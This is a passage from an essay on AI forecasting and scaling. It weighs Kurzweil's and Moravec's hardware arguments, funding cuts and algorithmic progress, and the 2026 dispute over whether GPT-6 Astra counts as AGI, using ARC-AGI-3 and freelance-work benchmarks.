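The last equation describes exponential growth. Kurzweil thought real growth was faster still, because spending on computers was rising too. Using 49 machines built during the twentieth century, he fitted a curve for the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars would buy:

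speed = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve gives about 10¹⁶ for 2023, near his estimate for a human brain, and about 10¹⁷ for 2026. Even on a generous count, a 1,000-dollar graphics card in 2026 reaches at most about a fiftieth of the 2026 figure. The curve also implies that price-performance should now be doubling every ten or eleven months. Epoch AI puts the doubling time for AI chips at 1.7 years, so growth has continued but has not accelerated as Kurzweil expected.

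Benford's objection about resistance applies here too, since growth towards a ceiling looks exponential at first. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and initially double every year. One has no limit, and the other two level off at a million and a thousand.

| Year | No limit | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
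| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 | 970 |
| 20 | about 1,050,000 | about 512,000 | 999 |

After five years the curves differ by only 3 per cent, which measurement error could easily hide. After ten years the lowest curve has clearly fallen behind, but the other two still look the same. A forecaster therefore needs a reason beyond the curve's shape to say where it will level off. Etzioni's warning about extrapolated exponentials applies to anyone who assumes that it won't.

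Some predictions that chips would soon stop improving have also been wrong. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress was nearly over. Similar articles appeared in 1996. Both times, manufacturers solved the problems, partly with methods that had existed in laboratories for years.

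Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument against the idea in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that strong AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. His reason was a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a mind, the more complicated the next layer turns out to be.

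If each new piece of knowledge becomes harder to find in proportion to how much people already know, Kurzweil's equation for the growth of knowledge becomes d*W*/d*t* = *bV*/*W*. Since *V* = *aW*, this equals *ab*, a constant, so knowledge grows by the same amount each year instead of exponentially. But if spending on research also doubles every year, the yearly gain doubles with it and growth is exponential again. A complexity brake can therefore exist unnoticed for as long as research spending keeps growing.

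In his reply in the same magazine, Kurzweil repeated his argument that the genome is too small to describe a hopelessly complicated brain. He also denied that software improves slowly, reporting that computers solved one standard planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This shows that software can improve enormously on a well-defined problem, but nobody knew how to define the one Allen was talking about.

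AI Impacts thought Allen had not given enough evidence to settle how fast either field was moving. He has so far been right about the brain. He was less accurate about the third route, because AI research began to speed up the year after his article, and the networks behind that progress did not depend on understanding the mind. His prediction about 2045 cannot be judged yet.

In Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a published debate, Ramez Naam objected that for many hard problems, exponentially more computing power brings only something like linear progress. This fits recent AI quite well. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has been multiplying. The comparison depends on the index, though, because nobody knows whether ten points near the top represent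 the same gain in intelligence as ten points lower down.

### Money and the AI winters

AI researchers have often blamed the delay on funders who lost patience. The best-known early case is the 1966 report of ALPAC, a committee that American government agencies set up in 1964 to assess machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and made interest in the subject "almost shameful".

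But Hutchins (2014) writes that before the committee existed, researchers had run into "semantic barriers", problems of meaning for which they could see no straightforward solution. The agencies created the committee because they were already worried about the field's progress. It concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much.

Twenty more years of funding would probably have paid for more hand-written rules. The method that revived machine translation came from IBM in the late 1980s, when researchers trained a statistical program on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. The method needed large amounts of translated text in digital form and computers that could process it, and researchers in 1966 had neither.

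Japan's Fifth Generation project is a useful comparison because nobody cut it short. From 1982 to 1992 the government spent more than 400 million dollars on it, hoping to build computers that would reason by carrying out many logical steps at once. Engineers built working machines, but few people outside the project used them. In his reply to Moravec, the physicist Włodzisław Duch recalled that the project had heavily advertised its logical inferences per second, but "not much came out of it". He took this as evidence that AI needed more than speed.

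Speed and money did not turn logical inference into general intelligence. A defender of the hardware explanation could answer that the machines were still far too slow. The project's most ambitious target was a billion inferences a second, which at a few hundred instructions each is less than a hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain. But nothing since then suggests that a hundred times more speed and money would have been enough.

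The expert-systems boom of the 1980s ended for commercial as well as technical reasons. Digital Equipment Corporation used one of these rule-based programs, XCON, to work out which parts a customer's computer needed, and reportedly saved about 40 million dollars a year. But by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and staff were changing about half of them every year. Many companies had problems that were harder to write as rules, and gained much less. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed that year because ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less money. Investors and funders then became wary of the whole field.

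In all these cases disappointment came before the cuts, as it did with the British cuts after Lighthill's report. Moravec described how the cuts could still have lengthened the delay. In the late 1950s AI laboratories had some of the largest computers in the world. Their budgets then shrank or had to cover more researchers, so they used falling prices to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and for thirty years AI programs ran at almost the same speed. A computer of about 1 MIPS cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, about $10,000 in the mid-1980s and $1,000 in 1990.

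General computer power grew about 100,000-fold over those thirty years. If AI researchers had always had top machines, they might have had about 100,000 MIPS in 1990, a thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain. They would have reached the full figure with the fastest supercomputer in 2005, but they would still have needed methods and training data that did not exist. Funding cuts probably delayed particular lines of research by years, but they do not explain why Simon's and Minsky's deadlines were missed.

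### What the success of scaling explains

AI has improved rapidly since 2012, as researchers gained far more computing power. This looks like strong support for Moravec, but methods also improved over the same period, and several studies have tried to separate the effects of computing power from those of better methods.

According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), growth in compute was the main cause of progress among leading language models. Training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while methods that all developers shared made each unit of compute 7.5 times as effective. That is about twelve doublings from compute and three from shared methods. Developers also differed in skill, and some needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same level. The study found that these private advantages mattered more for small, cheap models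 than for the most capable ones.

An earlier, higher estimate was that better methods had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small modern network, removed improvements such as better ways of adjusting its connections, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Others described in earlier research added less than another factor of ten, which left more than 99 per cent of the estimated gain unexplained.

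Gundlach and colleagues found much of this gain by comparing networks of different sizes. An LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers used before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives a factor of 77 for the largest models of 2017 and several hundred for those of 2023. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, most of it from the switch to transformers. This is an extrapolation, because their largest networks had fewer than 30 million connection strengths, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023.

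Better ideas and faster computers may not be separate explanations for the delay. A researcher who had invented the transformer in 1990 would probably have seen little benefit from it on the computers of that time, and might well have abandoned it. Epoch AI reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the most important advances. This would help explain why so many AI researchers thought they lacked ideas, when they also lacked the computing power to recognise a good one.

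It is still uncertain how much of AI's progress comes from computing power and how much from better methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make AI models about three times cheaper to run each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. That is a substantial gain even compared with the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions can alter estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. It also warns that much of this progress may come from better training data, including more carefully selected human writing, rather than from better programming.

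The success of scaling therefore supports a modest version of Moravec's explanation, that computing power determined the pace of progress and researchers found suitable methods once they had enough of it, but not the simpler forecast that strong AI arrives when a computer matches the brain's computing power.

If compute has been the main cause of AI progress, future progress also depends on spending. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories have been increasing their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which they can do only until they use most of it. If a training run costs a billion dollars in 2026 and the cost rises 3.5-fold a year, a run will cost about 150 billion in 2030 and 1.8 trillion in 2032, nearly twice what companies now spend on all AI equipment in a year. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue until 2030. Once the growth in compute ends, AI should improve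 more slowly unless better methods make up the difference.

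## Whether strong AI has arrived: the claims and debates of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in OpenAI's largest training run so far. Within three days, OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive had both said that AGI was here.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on the day of its release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He thought that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era."

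Brockman also hedged his claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he said readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said only that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, he had once expected a single moment but told reporters that AGI had come gradually. A claim about an era is harder to refute than a claim about one model, because any later success will seem to confirm it.

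His view had changed quickly. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* that in April he had described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was much blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI on getting from ChatGPT to Astra in four years, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. He did not define AGI. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that both men's companies had supplied OpenAI and stood to gain from the claim.

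Huang had made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could build a technology company worth a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman "didn't say forever". Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept this definition of AGI. A company can briefly be worth a billion dollars because of one popular app, and its founder may still be bad at most other intellectual work.

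OpenAI's official launch posts listed test results and did not use the term AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

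### The replies

Gary Marcus, the psychologist who debated Bengio in 2019, answered Huang within hours. He wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But in a first reaction to the Astra model, which gleem quoted on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, he accepted that it looked like a genuine advance. He expected it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

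Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find simple tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and said he would eat his hat if they didn't. He is probably right, but his test may be too strict. People also fail at trivial tasks, such as comparing the lengths of two lines in an optical illusion, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. It matters more whether such failures stop a system from doing ordinary work.

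Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. One describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That reasoning supports the weaker conclusion that nobody can yet say whether Astra is AGI.

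The AGI Society, which runs the field's research conference, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, including Turing's imitation game, Nils Nilsson's employment test, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a house it has never seen. Astra's results covered several of the abilities that such tests measure, but nobody had tested it on others. The Coffee Test also requires more than strong AI in the forecasters' sense, since making coffee is physical work.

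Some of the people who popularised the term AGI were unconvinced too. Ben Goertzel used it when talk of thinking machines could ruin a researcher's reputation. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is odd, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be strong AI. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. Efficient learning is part of some definitions of AGI, but a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work without it.

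### ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's supporters most often cited Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to try actions to see what they do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, counts how many actions a player needs because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A program that tried every possible action might eventually finish a game without understanding it.

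ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

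In the standard harness, a model's hidden reasoning is lost between requests, and only the notes it writes carry forward. Suppose Astra tries and rejects five ideas, works out that a blue tile turns a bridge, and notes only that rule. At the next request it no longer has a record of the rejected ideas, so it may waste moves on them again. The adapted harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long.

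Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort show how much this mattered.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapted harness and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapted runs were also faster and cheaper. The famous 99.9 per cent is the best of six runs, but the worst was only slightly lower, at 96.7. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6 per cent, the score for maximum effort.

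ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also lets the organisation compare all companies' models on the same terms. For a comparison with people, the adapted harness seems fairer, because the human players could remember their earlier moves, even though they had no notepad.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that these were different tests, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. The correction is fair, but the headline goes too far. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the record tripled Sol's score, which would raise 7.8 per cent to only about 23. With the standard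 harness alone, Astra's score was eight times Sol's, so most of the improvement came from the model.

Scores had risen again two months later, in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with the adapted harness and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard harness, on which the best score eight months earlier had been under 1 per cent.

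With the adapted harness and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and needed about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. It still declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do, and ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

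### Paid work and easy questions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better test of that definition. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at first. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

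In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra, the model that Huang credited with AGI, scored about 21 per cent. It therefore fell short of the professional on nearly four in five projects, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at "most" valuable work.

An AI about as good as the professionals would score somewhere above 50 per cent on this measure, not 100. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects, each would match or beat the other on at least half of them, with the exact share depending on the number of ties. Fable's 41.3 per cent is not far below that level, and AI made most of the progress towards it in thirteen months. But the projects are separate jobs that someone can do alone at a computer, so a high score would be little evidence that AI could manage staff or get better at one job over several months.

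Astra's other results were just as uneven. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own figures, which include 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a set of business tasks that take several steps in different programs. Almost anyone who could do the mathematics could learn to do the office work. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as Sol, and fell in the firm's ranking for workplace tasks.

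In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for weaknesses in AI models using 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required the right answer every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

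A small error rate matters a great deal in long jobs. A worker who gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and never checks anything will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time. Real agents do check their work, and some mistakes are harmless, so this exaggerates the problem, but it helps explain how a model can pass nearly every test question and still need supervision. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that GPT-5.6 successfully moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but that he had to watch over it for three hours.

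These results count against the claim that strong AI had arrived in September, if strong AI means one system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They don't show that it is far away. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions because models had failed to answer them correctly, and the best models now get nearly all of them right.

### Two years or fourteen

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI has not arrived but is close. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* follows his estimates from December 2025 to October 2026. The first row of the table adds what he said in January 2025.

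| When he spoke | His estimate | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 or 2029 |

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October, and the late end of his range had moved about six years closer since December. But his latest dates are almost the same as those he gave at the start of 2025. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously, which is a reason to treat his shorter estimates with some caution.

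In April he named the problems he thought researchers still had to solve. AI systems do not keep learning from experience, lose track of details in long tasks, and make basic logical mistakes even though they can solve very hard problems. His colleague Shane Legg expects minimal AGI at about the same time.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

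Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Ege Erdil expected a longer wait. His median date for full automation was 2040, but he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil therefore disagree less than it appears from their headline dates of 2030 and 2040, since some of the gap comes from predicting different events. Patel's main forecast is expert-level AI in every field by 2030. This is similar to an outcome to which Erdil gives a one-in-five chance, though Patel's forecast allows more time and does not require an intelligence explosion. Full automation is a later milestone than expert-level AI because it includes manual work, and household robots are still unreliable.

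They still disagree about how much one can infer from the proofs of 2026 about other kinds of work. Patel treats mathematics as the first of many fields. That argument is strongest for AI research, where a new training method often gives a measurable result. But an experiment can take weeks and a great deal of computing power, whereas a computer can check a proof quickly. The argument is weaker for a field such as diplomacy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was right. Even Erdil's date of 2040 is early compared with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert gave 2050 for a milestone that leaves out physical work.

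### Rapid progress without rapid growth

The political writer Richard Hanania thinks AI companies have clearly been right that AI would get much better very fast, but he questions their prediction that it would transform the world. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asks. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because AI has improved so much.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that after a method is invented, companies still have to build useful products with it and people have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. Factories, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned whole buildings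 around many small motors.

This could explain why growth has not accelerated, but it does not show that strong AI is missing.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect, however, because factory owners had to work out for themselves where to put electric motors. A machine that could do any desk job as well as a person could help to redesign the office, and it could start much as a new employee does, with an email account and a manager. If it was cheap, companies would have a strong reason to use it at once. Companies mostly use AI under close supervision, which is some evidence that it can't yet replace an employee, although liability and regulation also slow them down, and Astra had been on sale for only three months by December.

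Financial markets offer another way to check what people expect. Halperin argues that Nvidia's share price, which fell 2 per cent on the first trading day after Huang's announcement, is a poor guide because too many other things affect it. He prefers real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow more. Both push interest rates up. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors expected growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates would be somewhere near 10 per cent.

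Roytburg reports that real interest rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and that Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. Rates are still far below what an economic explosion would imply. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates on American government debt fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major AI releases. Halperin thinks this suggests investors were disappointed.

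Interest rates reflect what investors believe, and investors can be as wrong as the forecasters who expected AI to take decades to solve a Millennium problem. Interest rates are also evidence about growth rather than about what machines can do. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, rates could stay low for years after strong AI arrives.

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes of this kind are mainly about history. People who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it often agree about the technology, but make different assumptions about how technological change usually happens and how far ahead anyone can predict it. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by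 2025 at the latest.

Their account fits the argument about growth quite well but the argument about Astra less well, because people can give a model a freelance project and see whether it can complete it.

### The AI effect and its opposite

Some supporters of the September claims think sceptics will never admit defeat. They can point to the AI effect, people's tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Musser writes that after each advance, from chess to chatbots, the field redrew the boundary between people and machines to keep the two separate, but that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it.

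Companies can gain from using a weaker standard for strong AI. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses and invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web. TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips. His motive is a good reason to ask for a definition, though it does not make the claim false. Sceptics have a motive too, since few people enjoy admitting in public that they were wrong.

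It can be fair to change a standard for intelligence, because a machine's success can show that a task needed less intelligence than people thought. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess, so it was reasonable to drop Hofstadter's standard. Even IBM, which had an interest in the result, said on its website for the match that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence.

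People have both lowered and raised the bar for conversation as a test of strong AI. The organisers of the 2014 contest lowered it when they announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test, even though it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its ignorance and its poor English. Since GPT-4.5 cleared Turing's own threshold in 2025, few people have treated conversation as proof of strong AI, which looks more like the AI effect. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that machines had obviously passed that point long ago, and suggested continual learning as the real sign of AGI. Here too, raising the bar is partly justified, since five minutes of small talk tests very little. Kurzweil and Kapor avoided shifting standards by fixing the rules of their bet in 2002.

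Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived with language models, which could do many things nobody had trained them to do. Norvig was not a habitual enthusiast, and had been sceptical about the singularity in 2007. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow despite its superhuman ability. This is a coherent use of "general intelligence", but strong AI has to be both general and as good as people, and the models of 2023 were not.

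Mathematics is the most recent case. Researchers had expected HLMI to come before a proof of Millennium difficulty, so the proofs of 2026 should have settled whether it had arrived. Many sceptics now say, however, that mathematics is special because a computer can check the answers. This resembles the AI effect, but other evidence supports the sceptics. GPT-6 Astra was nearly perfect at very hard mathematics but failed at most freelance projects, so skill at mathematics does not guarantee skill at freelance work.

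People can also lower the bar in mathematics by treating the abilities of different systems as if they belonged to one. AGI Society notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra, and that Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

Marcus set a standard for AI in December 2024, before any of these results. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it succeeds. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent sure of winning to justify the bet on money alone.

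Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, but after Huang's post he turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The list is older than that definition, so Marcus did not invent it to exclude Astra, but Forrester is right that the list is much harder to satisfy. gleem counts four tasks that ordinary adults could do, such as following the plot of a new film, two that need an expert, and four that would stretch the most gifted people, such as writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. A machine that could do everything in the first two groups would complete only six tasks, and Brundage would still lose his bet. Failing to complete eight tasks therefore would not show that strong AI had yet to arrive.

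AI has made visible progress on some of the tasks. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and ARC-AGI-3 tests a simplified form of that skill. Another is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the task requires it for arbitrary proofs. When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks.
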